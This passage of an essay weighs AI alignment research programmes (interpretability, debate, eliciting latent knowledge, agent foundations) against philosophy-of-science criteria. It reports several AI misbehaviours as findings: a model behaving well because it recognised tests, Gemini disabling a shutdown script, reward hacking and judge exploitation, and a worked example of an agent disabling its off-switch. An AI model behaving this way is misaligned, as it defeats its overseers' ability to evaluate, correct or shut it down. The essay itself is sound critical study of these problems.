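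Other interpretability methods have also had disappointing results. One popular method highlights the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision, but its pictures barely changed when researchers replaced the weights in whole layers with random numbers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried another set of sentences. A DeepMind team spent months tracing one ability in a model with 70 billion parameters, and its explanation partly failed when the format of the task changed slightly. These methods differ considerably, so their failures are less likely to share a cause than those of several sparse autoencoders.

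The argument about length is strong against the ambitious reading but weak against the modest one, because a short explanation of one behaviour can be correct even if no short explanation covers everything. Hendrycks and Hiscott also recommend an alternative, representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Researchers who take this approach stop searching for small parts but still hope to find something readable inside the network.

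In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, answers the charge that interpretability has produced nothing useful. He cites Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, who in 2013 used a new way of explaining an image network's decisions to design a better network. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, small circuits that continue a pattern from earlier in a text, led to better designs for another kind of language model. Potts says he could make the list very long. But most of his examples are of people making AI perform better, which supports the modest reading of the core without showing that the agenda makes AI safer. Neither his list of successes nor Hendrycks and Hiscott's list of failures includes a count of all the attempts.

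Nanda's team at Google DeepMind chose to change its aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda presented in a talk on 1 December (*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, 2025), reports that the team spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off in sparse autoencoders between reconstructing activations accurately and using few latents, but learned little about whether sparse autoencoders were useful. The team now picks a safety goal, finds a task on today's models that tracks progress towards it, and tries the simplest methods first.

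Its main example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent for misbehaviour on existing alignment tests, largely because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference in activity between a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted that direction while the model ran, and the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did no better. In another case, DeepMind's team wanted to know why Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. They read its written reasoning, without needing to look inside the network, and saw that it was confused about which instruction took priority. After they clarified the prompt, Gemini always complied.

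The team also limits open-ended exploration to about two weeks, with at most one extension if nothing testable has come of it. Feyerabend would object that the length is arbitrary. DeepMind's answer is that some limit is needed to stop researchers from drifting for months, and that they can always attack the same problem another way. One reader of the essay objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. DeepMind accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks that too many already do.

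Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks understanding matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example that a model is honest or that it is pretending to be. He also thinks a method that people understand is more likely to keep working on future systems, or at least to give some warning before it fails.

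Gao says that progress is measurable, because researchers can delete everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the model still performs the task. In 2022 one such circuit for a simple behaviour contained over two dozen attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between words), each with 64 channels, for a total of more than 1,500. His team now explains behaviours of similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it does this in small models that it trained from scratch to be simple, so the comparison favours the new method. He also reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures anyone has devised. That result is equally consistent with his hope that there is plenty of room to improve and with Hendrycks and Hiscott's view that the aim is impossible.

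A sceptical reader commented on the essay that answering any question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere in it. The reader could not see how Gao's aim differed from the pragmatic one if Gao would accept less than certainty.

Lee Sharkey, who wrote the essay denying that the field is pre-paradigmatic, treats the failures of sparse autoencoders as anomalies in the field's existing paradigm. For example, a latent for a general concept often fails to activate when a more specific latent covers the same case. Larger autoencoders also keep finding concepts that smaller ones left in their reconstruction error. Smith and colleagues refer readers to a longer list of such faults in Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other groups. Sharkey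 wants to decompose a network's weights instead of its activations. The pieces should add up to the original weights, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. Gao also considers this approach promising. It is a new extension in the ordinary sense, and people can judge it by the tests that sparse autoencoders failed.

Amodei wants the field to speed up and more people to work on it, because he worries that very powerful systems may arrive before anyone can inspect them properly. He wrote a month after DeepMind published its negative results, but work on circuits impressed him more. Researchers could trace the steps a Claude model takes when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It activates a feature for Texas before it answers Austin.

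### Whether DeepMind changed programmes

In its essay, the DeepMind team says that its new work is broader than mechanistic interpretability. Under the heading "Aren't You Just Giving Up?", the team answers "Maybe?" and then agrees that it has given up on complete reverse-engineering. If the ambitious reading is the programme's core, the team has left the programme.

The team has kept the modest reading, though. In a footnote, it describes networks as having some legible structure that drives their main behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and it attributes past successes to the legible part. Laudan would probably see one continuous tradition, since the team still uses most of the same tools and assumptions. Either description is acceptable because the team announced what it was dropping and why, which Descartes did not do when he redefined "motion".

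A different risk of the new scope is that almost every success in AI safety could count as a success for interpretability. The scope includes any work that uses a model's internals and any work that explains a model, including reading what the model writes. The Sonnet 4.5 result made a safety test more informative, but DeepMind describes it as using internals more for control than for understanding. It is therefore evidence that the method is useful, but it adds little support for the programme's core.

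*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers must commit to either understanding or better scores. DeepMind fairly replies that a task can test understanding. For example, researchers can train a hidden goal into a model and see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it, or they can predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour.

### The global workspace result

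The most important result since the pivot came from Anthropic in July 2026. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) drew on global workspace theory from neuroscience. According to this theory, most of the brain's processing is unconscious, and we can report and reason with only the small part that enters a shared workspace. The team, which included Subhash Kantamneni from the probing study, looked for something that plays a similar role in Claude.

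They did not use a sparse autoencoder to find it. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, rests on the question of which words a pattern of activity makes the model more likely to say, now or later. They nudge the activity h at a middle layer, measure the effect on the activity at the final layer, and average over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

The model already has a table W that turns final-layer activity into a score for every word in its vocabulary. So W·J·h, after some rescaling, gives a ranked list of the words that h tends to lead to. Each word also gets its own direction in the middle layer. Usually no more than about 25 of these directions are strongly active at once, and the J-space is the set of patterns that can be built from so few of them.

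In one experiment, the team told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction and changed nothing else, the model answered "Rugby". In another experiment, they told it to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" at middle layers and "seven" at later ones, though neither number appeared in the text.

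Whether these results count as novel successes depends on what went into building the lens. The team designed it to find things the model can say, and acknowledges that some link with what the model says was to be expected, so by Worrall's standard the soccer experiment deserves little credit. More credit is due for a further comparison, in which the team recorded the activity that a concept produces and split it into the part inside the J-space, which held only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, and the part outside it. Swapping the part inside put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the part outside at the same strength. That 5 per cent fell to zero when the team also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

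The riskiest prediction was that if a model reasons silently with the same representations it uses to produce text, then training that changes what it would say if asked should also change what it does. The team trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour in uninterrupted conversations also improved, although the team had not trained that behaviour. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens, and removing the corresponding directions largely undid the improvement. However, training a model to talk about honesty might make it more honest for ordinary reasons. The removal test partly answers this objection by showing that the improvement depended on the directions the theory had identified, but ordinary learning might depend on them too.

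Anthropic invited comments from outsiders, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who had helped to develop the workspace theory. They report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the study was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Such questions give some protection against choosing only favourable tests. *J-Space*, an explainer on the website Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, but this does not come close to independently repeating the main experiments.

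The paper supports the modest reading of the core and the idea that concepts are directions, but it gives much less support to the ambitious reading. The J-space, the part of the network's activity that the lens can read, never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in that activity. The model can still speak fluently and do much routine inference when the J-space is suppressed. The lens also works only for concepts that fit into a single token, unless researchers extend it.

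### Amodei's deadlines

In April 2025 Amodei gave two dates by which to judge the programme. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years (2030 to 2035) interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", a dependable way to diagnose faults even in very advanced systems.

As of October 2026, neither date has passed, although the first is less than three months away if "by 2027" means by the start of that year. The goal is hard to check because Amodei did not say which problems count, how many are "most", or how many false alarms "reliably" allows.

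Gurnee and colleagues report progress in this direction. In a model trained to exploit the biases of the systems that grade it, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In alignment tests it sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", and when the team removed the corresponding directions, some models behaved worse. These are detections in chosen cases and don't establish a detection rate. Amodei also cites an exercise in which several teams, some using interpretability tools, found a flaw that colleagues had planted in a model. DeepMind's team admires that exercise but points out that the investigators had the training data, which contained some obviously suspicious documents, so part of the work amounted to a clever search.

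A fair test of the 2027 goal would use a range of planted and natural faults unknown to the investigators. It would count misses and false alarms, and include a second group of investigators who could only talk to the model. If the second group found as many faults, Anthropic might be able to detect most problems by 2027 without interpretability deserving the credit.

### Rating the programme

By Lakatos's criteria, sparse autoencoders were degenerating as a tool for detection by early 2025. Researchers had released eight designs between October 2023 and December 2024, and these improved on the programme's own measures. But when Kantamneni and colleagues compared the designs as probes, they found only a slight upward trend that could have been chance. The prediction about unfamiliar requests was bold enough to meet the theoretical condition for a time, but it turned out false. Sparse autoencoders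 did better as a tool for discovery. One group came across latents that respond to people and things the model has learned facts about, which nobody had designed the tool to find. By adjusting these latents, the group could make the model invent answers or refuse easy questions.

The wider programme counts as progressive on the same criteria because of the workspace study. This verdict is provisional, since it depends heavily on one company's experiments on its own models. It also applies only to the modest core. The ambitious programme has made its circuits far smaller, but in specially built models, and it has yet to predict anything about a commercial model that simpler methods could not.

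Laudan would count the detection of harmful intent as an anomaly for sparse autoencoders, because a rival method solves the problem. Nobody who needs a detector today should rely on them. His rule for pursuit is harder to apply. Progress was slow in the months after the first big results in 2023, by DeepMind's account, and seems to have picked up since. But the field also grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025. If that means from 5 to 250, the field would need fifty times as many results a year just to match the old rate per person. Laudan's rule might therefore favour joining the field even if the rate per person does not.

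A Bayesian gives a more patient verdict, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone gives the ambitious core a probability of 0.5 and, if it is true, an even chance that current sparse autoencoders isolate the concepts that networks use. If they do, each has a 0.5 chance of failing to beat the baseline on a given task, since good concepts may not help much. Otherwise the chance of failure is 0.95. After four independent failures, her calculation looks like this:

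| Ambitious core | Autoencoders isolate concepts | Prior | Chance of four failures | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.016 |
| True | False | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.204 |
| False | False | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.407 |

Her belief in the autoencoders falls from 0.25 to about 0.02, while her belief in the ambitious core falls only from 0.5 to 0.35. If the four failures overlap so much that they count as only two, her beliefs fall to 0.08 and 0.39. So she can agree with Lakatos that the tool was failing and still think it reasonable for Gao to keep going.

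The workspace study should then raise her belief in the ambitious core, by an amount that depends on how likely the same result would be in a network with only some readable structure. If it would be two-thirds as likely there as in a fully readable network, her belief rises from 0.35 to about 0.45. If it would be only a sixth as likely, her belief rises to 0.76. The lower figure seems closer to the truth, because the study found readable structure in less than a tenth of the activity.

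## Debate, eliciting latent knowledge and agent foundations

Interpretability researchers could test sparse autoencoders on a task and find that a simpler method did better. Proposals in debate, eliciting latent knowledge and agent foundations have fewer chances to fail this way, because they are meant for systems that outperform people at nearly everything, and nobody has such a system to test. Researchers mostly test these proposals by trying to think of a case in which they would fail. Mathematicians treat conjectures in much the same way, and Lakatos's first major work was about what they do when they find a counterexample.

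### Counterexamples and hidden assumptions

Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, published as four articles in 1963 and 1964, is an imaginary classroom argument about Euler's formula for polyhedra, V − E + F = 2. A student who meets an exception such as the hollow cube can redefine "polyhedron" to exclude it.

He can also restrict the claim. A picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, so he might say that the formula holds only for solids without a hole through them. That is safer, but it rules out too much, because the formula does hold for a cube with a square hole drilled through it, where 16 − 24 + 10 = 2 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

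Going back to the proof to look for an unnoticed assumption is more useful. Augustin-Louis Cauchy argued that if we remove one face of a polyhedron, we can stretch the rest flat like a rubber sheet, which makes the counting easy. A picture frame's surface won't stretch flat. Once mathematicians saw that the proof depended on flattening the surface, they could ask what happens when that is impossible. They found that each hole through a solid lowers the total by two and each ring-shaped face raises it by one. The drilled cube has one hole and two ring-shaped faces, so the changes cancel.

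Mathematicians could remove the exception by redefining the term or restricting the claim, but they had to find the hidden assumption to know what to expect from solids they had not yet examined. The same distinction applies to repairs to an alignment proposal.

### The debate proposal

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed training AI systems by having two of them debate the answer to a question and rewarding the one that a human judge declares the winner. The agenda's central claim is that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie, so systems that learn to win will learn to be honest.

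*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system submits a large change to a program, and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. They narrow the dispute step by step until it depends on which version of a library the company's servers use, which the judge can check without reading the program.

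Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved in their 2018 proposal that a judge who can do only a modest amount of checking can, with two perfect debaters, settle every problem in a class called PSPACE. This class includes deciding whether White can force a win on a board of any size, provided the games are not too long. The full tree of moves and replies grows exponentially, but the judge only has to follow the one line that the debaters choose. The proposal also reported a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. A judge that saw six random pixels named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time, which rose to 88.9 per cent when two debaters chose the pixels.

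### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people played the debaters, often on physics questions that the judges could not answer. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and at first the team found a fix for each. Some avoided giving precise answers, so the team made them state separate claims that an opponent could challenge. Others changed the meaning of a word during the debate. For AI debaters, the fix was to save a copy of the system at each statement, so that the opponent could question a copy that had no access to later statements. In theory, this cross-examination extended debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class of problems in which the full argument can be exponentially long.

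The team then found a trick that it could not counter. Suppose the question is whether a 617-digit number has any prime factors other than itself. A quick test shows that it does, but nobody knows how to find them. The dishonest debater says there are none and splits his case into two claims, that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it. One claim must be false, but his opponent can't say which without finding a factor. If she picks one at random, he splits it again.

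Barnes and Christiano called an argument obfuscated when both debaters know that it contains a mistake but neither knows where. If an argument has 10,000 steps and three are wrong, a judge who checks 100 of them at random has only about a 3 per cent chance of finding a mistake. The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones may look the same. Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, one debater says that it is probably sound, the other says that it probably isn't, and nearly every step the judge checks is correct. The team could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions it had been studying.

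The 2018 theorem explicitly assumed that debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumed, without saying so, that a debater who knows an argument is wrong can find the flaw. Without that second assumption, Barnes and Christiano thought that judges could trust only conclusions that a debater can establish with an argument short enough for the debater to work through. This was a large retreat from NEXP, but they had learned which debates would fail, and this implied that other methods that break a question into parts would fail in the same cases.

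### Two repairs

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, removes the need to search for the mistake. It requires the honest debater to win with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge's work grows only in proportion to the length of the question, and ideally he consults human judgement a fixed number of times. To achieve this, a debater writes out the whole argument and the opponent points to a step, so a person may need to check only one step of a million-step argument.

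This restricts the claim, in a principled way, to problems where a debater can write out every step in a form that a person could check. In the programming example, the system would have to document how and why each piece of code works. The great attraction of the original proposal was that debaters could skip most of this.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to recover the shortcut in 2025 by giving the debaters different jobs. The prover, Alice, answers the question and breaks her argument into a few subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only has to give the probability that each subclaim is true, not find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks his probability is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. She earns a reward if Bob's new probabilities conflict with his old one in the direction she named. In the last round, a person checks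 the answer directly.

Suppose Alice's argument has q subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 1/q chance of being false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 1/q. She therefore gains very little, and can no longer win by demanding that he find the mistake.

But this also lets Bob defeat a sound argument by doubting many of its steps a little. The theorem therefore requires arguments to be ρ-stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion, and the chance of that is at most 4ε, so ρ is 4. A chain of ten steps that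 must all be right is more fragile. If one step chosen at random is wrong, each step has only a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 10.

Let d be the number of times Alice breaks a claim down. The theorem has two parts:

- If Alice has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- If Alice gives the right answer only a fraction s of the time, there is a Bob who can hold her average to s/ρ^(d+1) plus a small error η.

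A developer could therefore tell from Alice's average reward whether training had worked. If no stable argument exists, Alice loses even when she is right, so the method becomes less useful but not less safe.

The second part is weaker than it sounds. The bound on Bob's size includes the factor 2^(3q)/η², so Alice can use only a few subclaims at a time. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, her honest reward may be as low as 1/256. If η is a tenth of that, 1/η² is about 6.6 million. This is an upper bound, so Bob might not need to be that large. But nobody could run the procedure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use to construct him, because it needs the correct answers at every step. They prove only that a suitable Bob exists, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds him.

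Stability is still more than a convenient restriction. It explains why obfuscation works on some arguments, and it implies that debate should do well on questions with many independent pieces of evidence and badly on questions that depend on long chains of reasoning, which researchers can test. The definition was also corrected in a way that resembles the revisions in Lakatos's classroom dialogue. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Three of the co-authors found the error and fixed it by using each subclaim's overall probability of being wrong.

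The fix doesn't help with the honest arguments that troubled Barnes and Christiano, many of which were long and fragile. In June 2026 Irving told the 80,000 Hours podcast that obfuscated arguments still had no good solution. He thought the same problem might affect any method in which systems help to supervise stronger systems.

### What the experiments have found

Experiments with real judges have mostly tested whether debate helps at all. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews the earlier experiments. Debate often helped when the debaters could read a text the judge could not see. The advantage shrank when the judge could read it too, so some of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting useful passages.

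Elasky and colleagues gave the judge all the information and tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In debate, one strong model proposed an answer and another copy criticised it. In the baseline, consultancy, only the proposer argued. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three pairs and made no measurable difference for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the criticisms instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues drew this explanation from the same five pairs and present it as a hypothesis.

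They also found that a single criticism gave almost all the benefit and that rebuttals added nothing measurable. This fits poorly with an agenda based on following a dispute down to one checkable point. But Irving told 80,000 Hours that current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of argument. The auxiliary hypothesis that today's models can debate properly may therefore be false, so the result is weak evidence about debate between better models.

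The largest recent test with people gives modest support for debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about little-known scientific developments, then showed them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after the debate. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

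The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the final score is not much better than chance. The percentages are consistent with 38 correct answers from 92 people before the debate and 53 after it. If all 92 people guessed, they would get at least 53 right about 9 per cent of the time. The score is low partly because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic.

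Weighted voting by groups of people did better, raising the score from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Results with weaker AI models as judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that drop could have been due to chance. When similar models deliberated in groups, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer adopted the right one.

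Training matters more than any of this for the original proposal, because debate was supposed to teach systems to be honest. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zachary Kenton and others as the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. In another study from that year, training with a weak judge made answers to mathematical problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Irving compares this to a Go program that trains only against one weak opponent, learns moves that beat that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one.

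These results provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. Carro and colleagues gave each debater about 300 words, too few for a 10,000-step argument. Researchers discovered the problem in experiments with people in 2020 and have since proposed theoretical repairs, but later experiments have hardly tested for it.

### Is debate getting closer to its aim?

The agenda's original aim was to let people supervise systems on questions they can't answer themselves. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) pursue that aim in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out how debate could form part of an argument that a system is safe to use. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on the same approach, reduces the task to two requirements. The rules must make honesty the best strategy once neither debater can gain by changing what it does, and developers need evidence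 that training has reached that point. The work on stability is directly relevant to the first requirement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that the wider argument still has many holes.

A critic can point out that each theorem covers less than the one before or needs a condition that is hard to check. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that two systems cooperate instead of competing. They reduce their disagreement to simple points that a weak judge can verify, because judging a contest of persuasion is too hard for such a judge. This keeps the idea of breaking a question down but drops the claim that competition favours the truth. If it works better than debate, that will count against debate's core.

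On balance, the problems are still close to the original aim. Obfuscated arguments, for example, matter to anyone who wants AI systems to explain their conclusions, because they need to know when to trust a long explanation. Debate meets Lakatos's theoretical condition because its repairs make new predictions. It has made less progress on his empirical condition, since the prediction about stable arguments has not yet been properly tested.

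### Eliciting latent knowledge

Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to learn anything a model knows, but concluded that debate might not be enough. Christiano returned to the problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit he founded in 2021. That December, he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published a report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. A person watching the video would see nothing wrong, but the predictor might represent the theft internally, because it has to account for the picture to forecast the video. The developers therefore train another part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions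 such as "Is the diamond still there?"

People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. Two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One translates the predictor's latent knowledge into plain language. The other works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. They give different answers only when the person is wrong, and nobody can correctly label those cases for the training data.

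ARC looked for a solution by having a "builder" propose a training method and a "breaker" describe a possible situation in which it fails. Two rounds went roughly as follows:

- The builder penalises complicated reporters, on the grounds that imitating a person is complicated. The breaker replies that the predictor may think in such unfamiliar concepts that translating them is more complicated still.
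- The builder penalises slow reporters. The breaker imagines a predictor so large that searching it for the truth takes longer than imitating a person.

ARC wanted a method that would survive every plausible story of this kind. In early 2022 it offered prizes for new ideas, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but nobody solved the problem.

The exchanges added knowledge in Lakatos's sense. Before the first one, a researcher might have assumed without noticing that translation is simpler than imitation. But these counterexamples are weaker than those in geometry, because nobody has shown that a network like the breaker's exists, whereas anyone can pick up a picture frame and count its edges. ARC argued in defence that imagining a failure takes an afternoon, while training a large model takes months. That is a good reason to start on paper, but a method that fails in the worst imaginable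 case might still work on every network people actually build.

Other researchers studied real models. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a model's knowledge without using any labels. They gave it a statement and its opposite and trained a probe to produce probabilities p and p′ that made

(p − (1 − p′))² + min(p, p′)²

as small as possible. The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalises sitting on the fence. The probe often picked out true statements. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind supplied a counterexample that people could run. Many features besides truth are consistent in this way, and when they added an irrelevant word to half the prompts, the probe could learn to detect the word instead.

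The same year, Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on cases where the models answered truthfully recovered most of the correct answers in the "Bob" cases, even on harder questions. This result is encouraging, but the models had learned their errors from people who knew the right answers.

### Heuristic arguments

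In late 2022, ARC shifted from trying to elicit a model's latent knowledge to trying to explain its behaviour. In the diamond example, the camera normally shows a diamond because there is one. If it shows a diamond because of a picture placed in front of it, the usual explanation no longer covers what the model is doing, and a monitor could raise an alarm without translating the model's internal representations.

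This needs a precise account of what counts as an explanation. A proof would be enough, but nobody expects to prove much about a large neural network. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu proposed heuristic arguments instead, in which one first presumes that quantities are independent, then revises the estimate when someone points out a connection between them.

Suppose a network does something dangerous only when two internal conditions hold together, and each holds for one input in 1,000. If we presume they are independent, we estimate that both hold for one input in a million. If we then notice that the same kind of input triggers both, the estimate rises towards one in 1,000. Testing the network on 10,000 random inputs would have only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing a one-in-a-million failure, so a reliable estimate from the network's structure would be very useful.

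So far, simpler methods have been hard to beat. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tried to estimate how often small language models produce rare outputs. Methods that extrapolated from the models' internal activity, which were closer to ARC's theory, did better than random testing but worse than testing that searches for the inputs most likely to cause the output.

By late 2025 ARC had set itself the more basic target of finding a method that reads a network's weights and estimates its average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs for the same computing time. In January 2026 ARC published a collection of tiny networks for people to practise on. The largest one its researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, whereas commercial models have many billions. They had tried and failed to understand one with 432.

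A critic could say that ARC started with the problem of detecting a stolen diamond and now studies the average output of toy networks, and compare this with Carnap's retreat to examples about coloured balls. David Matolcsi, who had spent time on ARC's agenda, published a long list of obstacles in 2025 and doubted that the plan would overcome them.

ARC can answer that Newton also began with a single planet. It has written down how better estimates should lead to explanations, and explanations to alarms. It also chose random testing, the obvious baseline, as the method to match. Researchers with no interest in ELK would want to know how to predict a network's behaviour from its weights.

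The current problems are much further from the original aim than those of 2021, but they are on a route that ARC described in advance. It would be a good sign if the networks ARC can handle grew many times larger each year. If ARC were still refining its definition of an explanation on networks with a few hundred parameters, its programme would look much like Carnap's.

### Agent foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, developed agent foundations from about 2014. The programme's core claim is that people can't reliably align a very capable agent until they understand, in mathematical terms, what good reasoning and decision-making are. MIRI's researchers often compared the situation with chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a procedure that would play perfect chess given unlimited computing power. It was useless in practice,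 but it showed that people understood what they were trying to build. MIRI thought nobody could yet describe such a procedure for a safe agent, even assuming unlimited computing power.

One gap was reasoning about mathematics. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what she believes, so it can't describe someone who is unsure whether an unproved theorem is true. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues filled much of this gap with logical induction, which treats beliefs as prices in a market:

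1. For each mathematical statement there is a share that pays 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the statement that day.
2. Each day a slow but reliable process proves a few more theorems.
3. Traders buy and sell shares. A trader may be any strategy that a computer can carry out in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time.
4. A trader exploits the market if his possible losses stay limited while his possible gains grow without limit, judging by everything proved so far.
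5. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit her prices.

If the reasoner always priced the claim "this digit is 7" at 0.2 for a series of very distant digits of π, a trader could sell a share in each claim. He would receive 0.2 each time and, if one digit in ten is a 7, pay out 0.1 on average. To stop him from profiting forever, the price must approach 0.1, unless some efficient calculation can predict the digits better. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist and gave an algorithm for one. They also showed that a logical inductor's beliefs become consistent in the limit and that it learns to trust its own future beliefs in a sensible way.

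The logical induction algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees put no limit on how long its prices take to become good probability estimates. But philosophers had wanted an account of uncertainty about mathematics long before MIRI existed, so the problem did not originate in MIRI's research programme. Nobody has shown how the result would make an actual AI system safer.

Corrigibility is closer to the original aim. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong studied a simple version in 2015. A numerical example shows the difficulty. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing its task, and there is a 0.3 chance that its operators will press a shutdown button first. If shutdown is worth 0 points, the agent expects 0.7 × 10 = 7 points if it leaves the button alone and 10 if it disables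 it, so it disables it. If shutdown is worth 20 points, the agent tries to get the operators to press the button.

Armstrong had suggested compensating the agent exactly, so that shutdown is also worth 10 points. The agent then has no reason to prevent or encourage someone pressing the shutdown button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. If maintaining the button loses the agent 0.1 points, it will let the button break. Soares and colleagues went through several such proposals, found a fault in each and left the problem open.

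The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since questioned their shared assumption that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. He proposed agents that have no preference between being shut down earlier and later. This differs from valuing both equally, because a tiny bonus breaks a tie but need not settle a choice between options the agent can't rank. In 2024 he and colleagues trained simple agents to behave roughly this way in small grid worlds. Of all the repairs in agent foundations, this is the closest to Lakatos's favoured kind, because it exposed a hidden assumption and led to something people could test, though the agents tested were far simpler than language models.

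### MIRI's change of course

MIRI was unusually frank in judging its own work. In its December 2020 strategy update, it reported limited progress on the research its leaders had been most excited about, and said they were looking for more promising paths. That research consisted mainly of newer projects that MIRI had begun in 2017 and largely kept private, so the verdict didn't apply directly to agent foundations, which continued.

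In January 2024 MIRI went further, putting policy first, public communication second and research third. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It had become more pessimistic about technical work succeeding unless policy gave the field more time. Its agent foundations team left later that year. MIRI had not announced that the core was false. By Laudan's distinction, its leaders could still accept the core while no longer thinking work on it was the best use of their time.

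Dovetail still works on the mathematics of agents, and Resolution, a research organisation that Irving co-founded in 2026, lists agent foundations, debate-like methods and learning theory among its research areas. Irving has announced a $160 million grant to Resolution from the funder Coefficient Giving, so theory no longer depends on a few small groups.

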